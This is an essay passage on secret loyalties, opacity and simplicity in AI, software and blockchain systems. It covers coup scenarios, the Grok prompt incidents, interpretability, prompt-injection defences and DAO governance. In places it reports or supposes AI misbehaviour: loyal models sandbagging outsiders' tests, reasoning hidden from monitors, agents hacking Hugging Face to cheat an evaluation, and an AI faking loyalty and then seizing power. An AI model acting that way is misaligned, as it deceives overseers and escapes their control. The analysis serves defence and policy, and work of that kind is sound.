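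Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who leads a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, and an AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders. Reeves does not start out planning to seize power, which fits Forethought's view that many plotters would be opportunists.

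### Private control and private understanding

Most of this argument is about who controls AI rather than who understands it. A president could stage a coup with drones that obey only him even if everyone understood exactly how they worked. Publishing a description of the drones would warn the public, but they would still follow his orders. Forethought therefore recommends dividing control. It proposes that no single person command enough military AI to carry out a coup, that armies buy from several independent developers, and that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

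A secret loyalty must be known only to insiders until it is used. If the army discovers in time that its drones are secretly loyal to a company executive, it can withdraw them before he uses them. The executive needs to know only that the loyalty exists and whom it serves, not how billions of weights produce it.

A developer's leaders may also be the only people who know how capable their best system is. In April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, and a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities by doing badly on outsiders' tests. A government that underestimated the system would have no reason to prepare for what it could do.

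### Grok in 2025

Events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come closest to a public example of undisclosed influence over a widely used AI system. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Early in 2025, users noticed that it seemed to play down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in February and gave the same explanation for a second incident in May.

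In the May incident, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists and courts have widely disputed, in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as business software. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised further checks on employees and a 24-hour monitoring team.

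xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, but did not name the person responsible. Grok told users that it was a "rogue employee". A chatbot has no special knowledge of what happens inside the company that runs it, so this is not evidence.

Grok 4, released in July, sometimes searched the internet for Musk's position on an issue before giving an opinion, which surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, recorded Grok 4 searching X for Musk's posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that it was an AI with no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had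 said and tried to agree. xAI then changed the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The new prompt told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If xAI's account is correct, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because nobody intended the behaviour. Users noticed the habit only because Grok displayed its searches, and even then they could not tell whether it was accidental or planned. The May change was intentional, but so clumsy that users noticed it almost at once. A change that affected only a few relevant conversations might have lasted much longer. The May incident is good evidence that one insider could alter a major chatbot without approval, but very weak evidence about whether anyone could hide a more careful change.

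The published prompts soon proved unreliable as a safeguard. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines in the prompt, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he urged the company to automate the process. Even an accurate copy would probably not have revealed the searches for Musk's views, since xAI attributed them to the model's own reasoning, not to an instruction.

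In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly. Anthropic was the only other developer in the comparison that published any, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none for their leading models. By April 2026, however, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic listing from around May 2026, shows that Grok's prompts were still public but had last changed six months earlier, although its description calls them "actively updated". xAI thus seems to have left the prompts online but stopped updating them in late 2025. It is unclear whether it has updated them since the listing.

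### What defenders have in their favour

Some people who expect secret loyalties to become a serious danger within a few years still think they are easier to defend against than hidden goals that a model acquires by accident in training. A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. Kwon and colleagues think this helps defenders, who can test whether a model treats particular people or states differently from others. A list of the most dangerous people a model could be loyal to, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, might have about 25 names. Adding every technical insider at the leading developers might bring it to 2,000, which is still few enough to test one by one.

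Defenders can also compare models from different companies. Suppose each company's model has a 10 percent chance of being secretly loyal to someone, independent of the others. The chance that three companies' models are all compromised is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all three serve the same person is even lower. An army that had the three models check each other's work would have a good chance of noticing a disagreement. Comparing models is less effective against accidental flaws, because companies that use similar training methods may all end up with the same flaw.

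A human plotter also leaves evidence that an accident does not. If he relies on AI systems to do the technical work, he has to tell them what he wants, and the company can keep and review those instructions. If investigators identify him, the company can dismiss him, prosecutors can charge him, and engineers can train a new model without him. These steps would be less effective if he worked for a foreign intelligence service, which could try again through somebody else.

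These advantages are weakest in the situation that worries Forethought most. If one developer is far ahead, no other model is capable enough to check its work. If the plotter runs the company, he may be able to demand access that nobody monitors. Forethought and the more optimistic camp therefore disagree more about how likely one developer is to pull far ahead, and whether anyone inside it could restrain its leaders, than about secret loyalties themselves. Even some of the optimists think such a lead is more likely than not.

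Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and his colleagues still think safeguards are worth having, partly because many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity came up. Some safeguards also need another party's consent to remove. For example, a government cannot rewrite the terms on which a company supplies it with AI on its own. This is a reasonable argument that safeguards make coups less likely, though they offer little protection against someone who is determined from the start and controls both the company and the government.

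Another reply is that training is too unpredictable for a plotter to rely on. In one experiment, researchers trained models on computer code with security flaws, and the models became malicious in ways that had nothing to do with code, even saying that AI should enslave humans. A model trained to favour one dictator might similarly start to defend dictators in general, and users would notice. The evidence so far gives this reply little support, because the loyalty in Lamerton and colleagues' experiment did not spread like this. But that loyalty was narrow, and a broad one would have to guide the model correctly in situations the plotter had not foreseen, including during the coup itself, which he could hardly rehearse.

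A plotter would also want to know whether the AI was actually loyal to him, but any test that showed this might also reveal the loyalty to an auditor. If he skipped the test, he could be badly wrong about his own system. Forethought raises the possibility that an AI with hidden goals could pretend to be loyal, help him seize power and then take it from him.

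## The case that no one understands the system well enough to be privileged

Some people argue that if the makers of a complex system cannot find out why it does what it does, they have no private understanding to exploit. They think most makers are in this position. A plotter who cannot tell whether his own AI is loyal to him, for example, has gained less than he hoped from having built it.

AI developers openly accept the premise. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its website for research on the insides of its models, Anthropic writes of modern large language models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

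### Why opacity might make people more equal

A writer in Eurozine describes a program from 2008 that stopped a Twitter bot from following spammers. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, and whether the account's description included words such as "free". Each yes added a point and each no subtracted one. The program treated any account with three or more points as a spammer. The writer therefore knew exactly how to get past it. A spammer who never put links in more than 17 of 20 tweets would pass the first check, but could have learned that limit only from the code or by a lot of trial and error.

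If the writer had instead trained a model on thousands of features of spam and ordinary accounts, a spammer who stole its weights would understand them about as well as the writer did.

The case for equality generalises from this comparison. Few people have the expertise to read a large conventional program, so its makers benefit from that difficulty as well as from any secrecy. The numbers in a trained model are obscure even to its makers, whose private knowledge is mainly about how they gathered the examples, which kind of model they chose, how they set it up and which features they told it to consider. They could publish all of this, and people would need less expertise to criticise it than to find a flaw in a million lines of code. Someone who learned that all the ordinary accounts in the training data belonged to English speakers could object to the filter without looking at its weights.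 If the law required such disclosure, makers would have little advantage over outsiders.

That is plausible for a spam filter but much less so for a model trained on trillions of examples, because nobody could read all that data even if the developer published it. The argument also leaves out that the writer would still have the filter, and could privately run one draft account after another through it until one passed, without learning why.

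### Programs that outlive their programmers

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that conventional software could become just as obscure to its owners. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on. Mathlab was based on explicit theories, so a user who disputed one of its answers, programming errors aside, was disputing a piece of mathematics and could look it up. The government and military programs had no such theory. Programmers had strung together techniques until these programs worked. Weizenbaum's examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

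Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on "incomprehensible programs", which Eurozine quotes at length. Teams write large programs over many years, and by the time anyone uses them, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work, so no person or small team understands how the programs work. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody knows the criteria behind such a program's decisions, and that these systems can only grow, because a substantial change may break them beyond repair.

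Even a fairly small program can be beyond anyone's understanding. Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly understand Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013. In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had already objected to the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do. He wrote that "there isn't any one programmer" when several people work on a program at once.

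But a program that nobody understands as a whole can still have parts that somebody understands very well. The James Gregory Telescope, the largest in Scotland, is more than fifty years old. Engineers have modified it many times, and the records of those changes are incomplete and scattered. According to Eurozine, the telescope now depends to a great extent on Roger Stapleton, a retired computer scientist who studied the layers of its technology in his spare time. His knowledge benefits the observatory, but a bank with payment software of the same age might also depend on one person, whose knowledge would become more valuable as colleagues left. That person would be the only one to know which old routine could still move money without leaving a record.

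Rosenberg and Weizenbaum argue in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that the harder a system is to understand, the more people have to trust it. This makes users more dependent on whoever runs the system, even if those people understand it little better than the users do.

### What developers know about their models

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said it was now concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*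 (2025). Two of the strongest groups in the field have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main near-term goal.

Some of the reasoning behind models' answers is also becoming harder for developers to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

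Researchers may understand less than they think. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

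Developers still know something about their systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

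Anthropic used this technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a narrower tool, a probe for an internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probe can detect the cheating without a full theory of the model.

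Tools like these are still unreliable. Anthropic runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not consider them good enough to be the main defence. Even so, they give some people more insight than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with versions trained for popular open models. Anyone with enough hardware can record those models' activations, but recording Claude's requires access to its weights, which Anthropic keeps private. The company therefore knows far more about what happens inside Claude than its customers do, although there is much it does not know.

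### When AI writes the code

Weizenbaum's programmers at least understood their own parts of a program when they wrote them, but a developer who relies on an AI coding agent may never understand that much. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives the example of an agent that finds a security flaw, writes a fix, updates the tests and submits everything with an explanation for a human reviewer to approve. The fix may remove the symptom but leave the underlying fault, while the tests pass because the agent wrote them to match the fix. A fluent explanation might still persuade the reviewer, even if it does not describe how the agent arrived at the change.

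Organisations have always depended on work that nobody checks completely, but Dykstra gives several reasons to treat agents differently. An employer can question or discipline a colleague who approved a bad change, but nobody answers for an agent's approval unless the organisation has decided who will. AI systems also sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds, while people often say when they are unsure. Agents produce changes faster than reviewers can absorb them. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may also be able to steer it.

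The ability to steer an agent creates a new kind of privilege. An employee who knows which documents a coding agent consults, and which changes tired reviewers approve without much scrutiny, could perhaps get a hidden feature into a product without writing any of it. She would not need to understand the rest of the code, and the record would list the agent as the feature's author.

Dykstra takes it for granted that no person or organisation will fully understand such systems, and asks organisations to keep proper track of what they do understand. This partial understanding counts as accountable if it meets six conditions:

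- People state its scope and the assumptions behind it.
- They can inspect the evidence without relying on the agent's word.
- A particular person or role is responsible for it.
- People record what remains unknown.
- Those who need to act can use it.
- Someone updates it when the system changes.

Dykstra derives five design principles from these conditions. The first is bounded delegation, in which people decide in advance what an agent may do alone, so the coding agent might write a fix but not add it to the product. The second is decoupled evidence, which means that the agent does not supply the only proof of its own work, and the reviewer runs tests that the agent did not write and could not alter. Third, the organisation tracks the assumptions behind each approval and reconsiders the approval when one of them fails. Fourth, it gives people the information their roles require, since an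 operator in an emergency needs different facts from an auditor. Fifth, it leaves people enough time and authority to intervene, and keeps a register of what nobody has tested or explained.

One of Dykstra's proposed measurements is how quickly an organisation notices that a change has made earlier evidence out of date. The Wisconsin lottery would have scored badly, because it kept relying on a security firm's approval after Eddie Tipton had changed the code.

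Dykstra reports no trial of the proposed framework and leaves open how to measure whether understanding is accountable. The framework mainly addresses attackers who exploit an organisation's ignorance, rather than organisations that exploit the public's. A register of everything nobody has tested would help an honest auditor, but a dishonest insider could use it to choose where to hide something. Dykstra accepts that full disclosure may sometimes be unsafe, so some people would presumably see more of the register than others.

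### A small advantage is enough

People can profit from a system they do not understand. Chris Volinsky's team competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, with a program that combined more than 800 models. He told a writer for Eurozine that no one could fully understand the program. His team could still measure how well it predicted people's ratings, and the prize depended on those predictions.

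To exploit a system, a creator only has to know more than the people on the other side of the deal. Suppose an automated system raises or lowers a price every few minutes, and people bet $1 at even money on which it will do next. Most of them guess and are right half the time. One of the system's creators is right 55 percent of the time. Her average gain per bet is

(0.55 × $1) − (0.45 × $1) = $0.10,

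which comes to $1,000 over 10,000 bets. She needs no theory of how the system works. She may simply have noticed in its private logs that it tends to repeat its last move.

Luck hardly matters over so many bets. If the bets are independent, chance typically moves her total by about $100 (the standard deviation), and she would lose money only if bad luck moved it ten times that far. Over only 100 bets, she would expect to gain $10, with a standard deviation of about $10, and would have roughly a 13 percent chance of finishing behind.

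She can also avoid detection by placing only a small number of bets on each account. Someone guessing has about an 18 percent chance of winning at least 55 bets out of 100, so 55 wins would not look suspicious. Practically nobody could win 5,500 out of 10,000 by guessing, but she could spread her bets over 100 accounts, and an investigator would have to connect them to notice anything odd.

Her advantage is fragile. If the house charged 10 cents a bet, she would only break even on average. If the other bettors noticed the same pattern, they would stop offering her even money. An update to the system could also end the pattern overnight. An insider who trusted a false theory, the kind of explanation that Méloux and colleagues warn about, would be guessing like everyone else, and might bet more because she felt sure.

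In computer security, an insider may need even less general knowledge of the system. Defenders are uncertain about the whole system, as Dykstra points out, whereas an attacker has to work out only one path through it. Someone who planted a backdoor in an AI model already knows that path.

The equality argument therefore does not establish that the public can predict the system as well as its creators can. Creators who train a model and hide nothing in it probably have a smaller advantage than creators who write every rule themselves, because they cannot tell from the weights what it will decide. But they may still have private logs, the training data and as many trial runs as their budget allows. They would have no advantage over the public only if none of these improved their predictions.

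### Control without understanding

If a system's creators understand it no better than anyone else, the people who rely on it have less reason to fear fraud and more reason to fear an accident. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They acted autonomously and, according to Goodfire, were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. It is hard to see what anyone at OpenAI could have gained from this. Lindsey mentions other cases in which AI systems, including Claude, directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden.

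A developer can usually stop or retrain a model without understanding it, just as a driver can brake without knowing how the engine works. But the developer has to act in time. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned that people might understand what a machine had done only when it was too late for their criticism to matter. Weizenbaum's programs pose a different problem, because their owners could neither safely change them nor manage without them.

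Aircraft engineers partly get around this by having separate teams write different versions of the most critical software. In a system with three versions, two that agree can override the third. This protects passengers from many mistakes that nobody has found or understood. It works less well if the versions share a fault, or if one group secretly controls all of them.

Ignorance can also be convenient for whoever is in control. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a 1972 passage in which Weizenbaum foresaw that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Suppose a bank's AI model begins to overcharge customers who rarely complain. Nobody at the bank planned this or can explain it, but the managers see that profits have risen and leave the model alone. If a customer objects, the managers can truthfully say they do not know how the model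 sets its prices.

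## The case for simple systems built from common design patterns

The managers could not give that answer if the bank set its prices with a page of written rules. A customer could read the page, or pay someone to read it, and point to the rule that caused the overcharge. Supporters of simple systems want outsiders to be able to check systems this way routinely. Creators would then lose much of their advantage, because anyone could learn how the system works in an afternoon. If a system must be longer than a page, its creators can still build it from common design patterns, so that people who already know the patterns have less to learn.

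### Economy of mechanism

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the classic statement of the idea. The first of its eight design principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design "as simple and small as possible". Ordinary use reveals many kinds of mistake, such as incorrect sums, but it seldom reveals mistakes that give people access they should not have, because normal users do not try to gain such access. Finding those mistakes requires inspecting the software line by line, which is feasible only if the software is small enough.

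Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about errors also covers features that an insider plants on purpose. The lottery generator that Eddie Tipton rigged worked correctly on at least 362 days a year, so people who only used it had almost no chance of noticing his code.

Security courses still teach Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of keeping designs simple. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints the original page for students, and *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* summarizes the principle as the claim that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as lessons from experience rather than proven results, because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws.

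Another principle on the list, least privilege, makes simplicity more practical for large systems. Every program should have only the powers it needs for its job, so that if someone misuses a power, investigators have fewer programs to audit. Suppose a trading program has 40,000 lines that predict prices and 500 lines that send orders and enforce a loss limit. If only the 500 lines can reach the exchange, an inspector can work out the program's maximum possible loss without reading the other 40,000. But she would still not know whether an insider was using the predictions to trade ahead of the program.

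### Buterin's "high priests"

In *Simplifying the L1* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin praises Bitcoin because a smart high school student can understand its whole protocol, the set of rules that every computer on the network follows. A programmer can write software that implements it as a hobby project. He argues that simplicity reduces the risk that a "technocratic class" will dominate a protocol, and leaves special interests fewer places to slip something in.

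Buterin admits that Ethereum has often failed to meet this standard, sometimes because of his own decisions. He blames its complexity for security risks, excessive spending on development and an insular research culture, and says that many of the benefits it was supposed to bring proved illusory. DL News' *Ethereum should be as ‘beautifully simple’ as Bitcoin, says Vitalik Buterin* reported that he aims to make Ethereum nearly as simple as Bitcoin within five years.

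Buterin put the point more sharply on X in January 2026, under the name vitalik.eth. He argued that even if hundreds of thousands of computers check every transaction, users have to trust "a small class of high priests" to tell them what a protocol does if it consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of code and several kinds of doctoral-level cryptography. He says such a protocol also fails the "walkaway test", because if the existing developers left, new ones could not easily replace them. He also thinks a system does not fully belong to its users if even the most technical of them cannot inspect it. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines ‘Simplicity’ Roadmap to Secure Ethereum’s Decentralization* (2026) summarised his worry as a blockchain too dense to verify independently.

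The dependence Buterin describes is what a dishonest developer would need to commit fraud, though he does not accuse Ethereum's developers of doing so.

### How to tell whether a system is getting simpler

Buterin proposes three measures of simplification. The most obvious is the number of lines of code. He says an ideal protocol fits on one page, or a few at most. He wants Ethereum to set a maximum length for its long-term specification, as the machine-learning project tinygrad does for its code.

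His second measure is how much difficult technology the system depends on, especially in its cryptography. Every cryptographic method assumes that some problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. A hash function, for example, turns any file into a short fingerprint, and people rely on two files with the same fingerprint being practically impossible to find. Buterin prefers a protocol whose security depends on a single hash function to one that also depends on lattices, a more elaborate mathematical structure. He ranks isogenies, which are maps between certain curves, last because "nobody understands isogenies".

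He exaggerates only slightly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny-based encryption scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core and used mathematics published in the 1990s. Specialists had studied the scheme for years without noticing the weakness. If one of them had noticed it and kept quiet, few others would have been able to find out.

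The third measure is the number of invariants, which are properties that always hold. For example, Ethereum now limits how much processing any one transaction can require, so people who write software for the network no longer have to plan for a transaction of unlimited size.

An invariant can protect users from code they have not read. Suppose a smart contract never lets more than 1 percent of its remaining deposits leave in a day. If an insider exploits a hidden flaw to withdraw the maximum every day, 0.99ⁿ of the money remains after n days. Taking half of it requires 69 days, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, so depositors have more than two months to notice. They only need to check the code that enforces the limit, and whether anyone can change it. In a crisis, though, the same limit would also keep depositors from withdrawing their own money quickly.

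Systems rarely get simpler without deliberate effort. Buterin explains that developers judge a proposed change by how much it would disrupt the existing protocol. Adding a feature causes little disruption, while removing one may break somebody's program, so additions outnumber removals. He therefore wants a regular process of "garbage collection" that removes or streamlines old features.

Most of this is still a plan. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) reports that Buterin expects Ethereum's design to change fundamentally by 2030, after one more ordinary upgrade in 2027. In July 2026 he said a series of upgrades would replace almost every major piece of the protocol. The new design relies heavily on modern cryptography that did not exist or was not mature when Bitcoin began in 2009, and few high school students will understand it. Buterin's defence of such a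 design depends on where the complexity is.

### Sealed and spread complexity

A short piece of code that affects everything else may be harder to understand than a long one that does a single job, so line counts can mislead. In *Encapsulated vs systemic complexity in protocol design* (2022), Buterin distinguishes encapsulated complexity from systemic complexity. Encapsulated complexity is sealed inside a component that other parts of the system can use without depending on how it works. Systemic complexity arises when the parts interact in so many ways that nobody can understand one without the others.

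Twenty components that all affect one another form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to consider. If each component communicates only with a central program, there are 20 connections to consider. Similarly, Buterin thinks a 10-line rule that interacts with everything adds more complexity than a 100-line function that people can treat as a black box.

One of Buterin's examples concerns networks that process transactions away from the main blockchain and then report the results to it. With fraud proofs, the blockchain accepts a result unless someone challenges it, and then it repeats the calculation. This rule is easy to explain, but it affects the whole system. Somebody needs a reason to keep checking, challenges have to arrive in time, and anyone who can block a challenge may be able to steal money. The alternative is a ZK-SNARK, a short mathematical proof that a calculation is correct. Writing the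 software for these proofs is very hard, but the rest of the system only has to check whether a proof is valid. Buterin expects SNARKs to be safer in the long run.

He acknowledges that sealing can fail. Longer code is more likely to contain bugs, and a seal can break when people start to use a component in a new way. For example, Ethereum stores its accounts in a branching structure called a tree, where each account has a smaller tree of its own. Other parts of the protocol could ignore this arrangement until developers wanted to divide the data into pieces. They then found that they could not predict the size of a piece, because any account's tree could grow without limit.

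Sealed complexity is less reassuring against insiders than against accidents. If only five people understand a component, other developers can use it without learning how it works, which makes it a good place for those five to hide something. Buterin's 2022 preference for sealed complexity is therefore in tension with his 2026 warning about high priests, although he recommends favouring it only moderately and in 2026 counts dependence on difficult components as a drawback in itself. A sealed component is more trustworthy if many independent people have examined it. The most widely used hash functions have had this scrutiny, because thousands of systems rely on them and cryptographers can make a reputation by breaking one.

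### Reading only the difference

The same reasoning supports using common design patterns in ordinary software. If many systems share a component, people can examine it once and apply what they learn to every system that uses it. Someone reading a new system can compare it with a known reference and concentrate on the differences.

Suppose the creators of a smart contract publish its 5,000 lines of code and say they started from a template that independent specialists have reviewed. A depositor's adviser downloads the template and uses a program to compare the two files. Exactly 4,700 lines match, so she has 300 left to read. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reading takes her 3 hours instead of 50.

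The more systems use the template, the more review time it saves. Reviewing 200 such contracts from scratch would take 200 × 50 = 10,000 hours. Reviewing the template once takes 47 hours and reading all the differences takes 200 × 3 = 600, for a total of 647. With so much less work to do, outsiders might well check contracts that nobody would otherwise review. The creators also know no more about the 4,700 shared lines than anyone else who has studied the template.

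The adviser has to check what the creators deleted from the template as well as the 300 lines they added. If the template has 4,720 lines, they have removed 20, and one of those may have been the check that stops a customer from withdrawing the same money twice. She also has to make sure that the code on the network is the code she read, that the specialists reviewed this version of the template, and that no proxy lets the creators replace the code later.

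Another gap is that two contracts with identical code can have different settings, such as owners, fees and time limits. For example, a template might let an administrator pause withdrawals in an emergency, which is reasonable if the administrator is a committee of depositors but not if it is the contract's author.

Components that have passed review can also become unsafe when combined. In December 2023 the security company OpenZeppelin disclosed a problem with two standard components for smart contracts. One let an intermediary submit requests on a user's behalf, and the other bundled several requests into one. Each worked properly alone, but contracts that combined them in a certain way let an attacker pose as any user. An adviser who skipped both components because each had passed review would have missed the problem.

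An unusual design makes this kind of comparison impossible and can keep outsiders from understanding a system. *Extrinsically adaptable systems* (Poss, 2018) lists ways a provider can obstruct people who want to work out how a product functions. They include secrecy, encryption, sealed cases and "alienation", which means choosing an unusual overall design when better-known ones exist. A dishonest creator could use alienation to publish every line of code and still leave readers without a familiar starting point. Deliberate alienation is also hard to prove, because an honest engineer may have had a good reason to try something new.

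Poss considers such obstacles fairly weak, because one determined person can work out the design and publish an explanation for everyone else. That is plausible for a popular phone, but a contract with 80 depositors may never attract such a person, and if a system's creators redesign it every month, any explanation would keep going out of date.

### Standard contracts for DAOs

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) already reuse a lot of code. OpenZeppelin publishes a free library of contracts, including one called Governor that runs proposals and votes. A DAO chooses modules that determine how many votes each member has, how to count them and what turnout a decision requires. It can also add a timelock, which delays an approved decision so that members who dislike it can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

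These modules solve problems that are easy to overlook. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency within a single transaction and used it to dominate a vote at Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. The attacker passed a proposal that handed over the project's funds, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The standard voting module counts the tokens that members held at an earlier moment, so tokens borrowed within a transaction carry no votes. A reader who knows the module can quickly check that a DAO uses it. OpenZeppelin also offers a standard guard against the kind of flaw that ruined The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, in 2016.

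Standard code does not guarantee that members control the organization. With OpenZeppelin's timelock, anyone with the "proposer" role can schedule actions. Normally only the voting contract should have this role, but if the founders keep it for themselves, they can schedule a payment without a vote. Comparing the code with the template would not reveal this, because the list of who holds each role is not part of the code. The delay before an action can be carried out is also a setting, and a DAO can set it to zero. Even if the code and roles are sound, one person may buy enough tokens to control the vote, as happened at Build Finance DAO. Still, a member who knows the template has only a few things to check, and she can check most of them on the blockchain.

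### Design patterns for AI agents

AI agents are harder to standardise because their most important component is a neural network that nobody can read line by line. But developers can standardise what surrounds it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to arrange an agent so that hostile text cannot take it over. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, which the agent then obeys as if it came from its owner.) All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

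In the simplest pattern, the action-selector, the model turns a user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as showing an invoice or cancelling an order, and never receives the results. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent chooses all its steps before it reads anything untrusted. A malicious email might then alter the wording of a report the agent had already planned to write, but it could not make the agent add a bank transfer.

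Other patterns divide the work between models. In the map-reduce pattern, separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, so one bad document cannot affect how the agent reads the rest. The dual-model pattern uses one model that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second that reads the text but has no tools. The first model refers to the second's answers only by label and passes them on without reading them.

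In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program for the task, and conventional software runs it. Context minimisation removes text that the agent no longer needs. For example, the system may use a customer's question to search a database, then delete the question, along with any instructions hidden in it, before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed these patterns to stop attacks by outsiders, but they can also limit what insiders can do. Suppose a purchasing agent's model is secretly loyal to one supplier. In an action-selector design, a customer who reads the list of permitted actions knows the worst the model can do, even if she knows nothing about its weights. If the model can recommend a supplier but not pay one, it can only bias the recommendation. The pattern gives less protection if the list includes an action as broad as "run this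 code", or if her staff approve every recommendation without checking it.

### What simplicity costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make agents less useful. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the language models of 2025 could offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents designed for particular jobs.

The loss in usefulness can be modest. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) tests a system called CaMeL, which combines ideas from the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules about where it may go. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as managing email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Many businesses would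 accept that difference for payments. But the tests do not show how much a restricted agent would lose on work that takes days and changes direction, which is where agents are now most valuable.

Some complicated systems are hardly better than simple ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will commit another crime. Its owner keeps the formula secret. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can quickly check such a list and object that it counts his sex against him.

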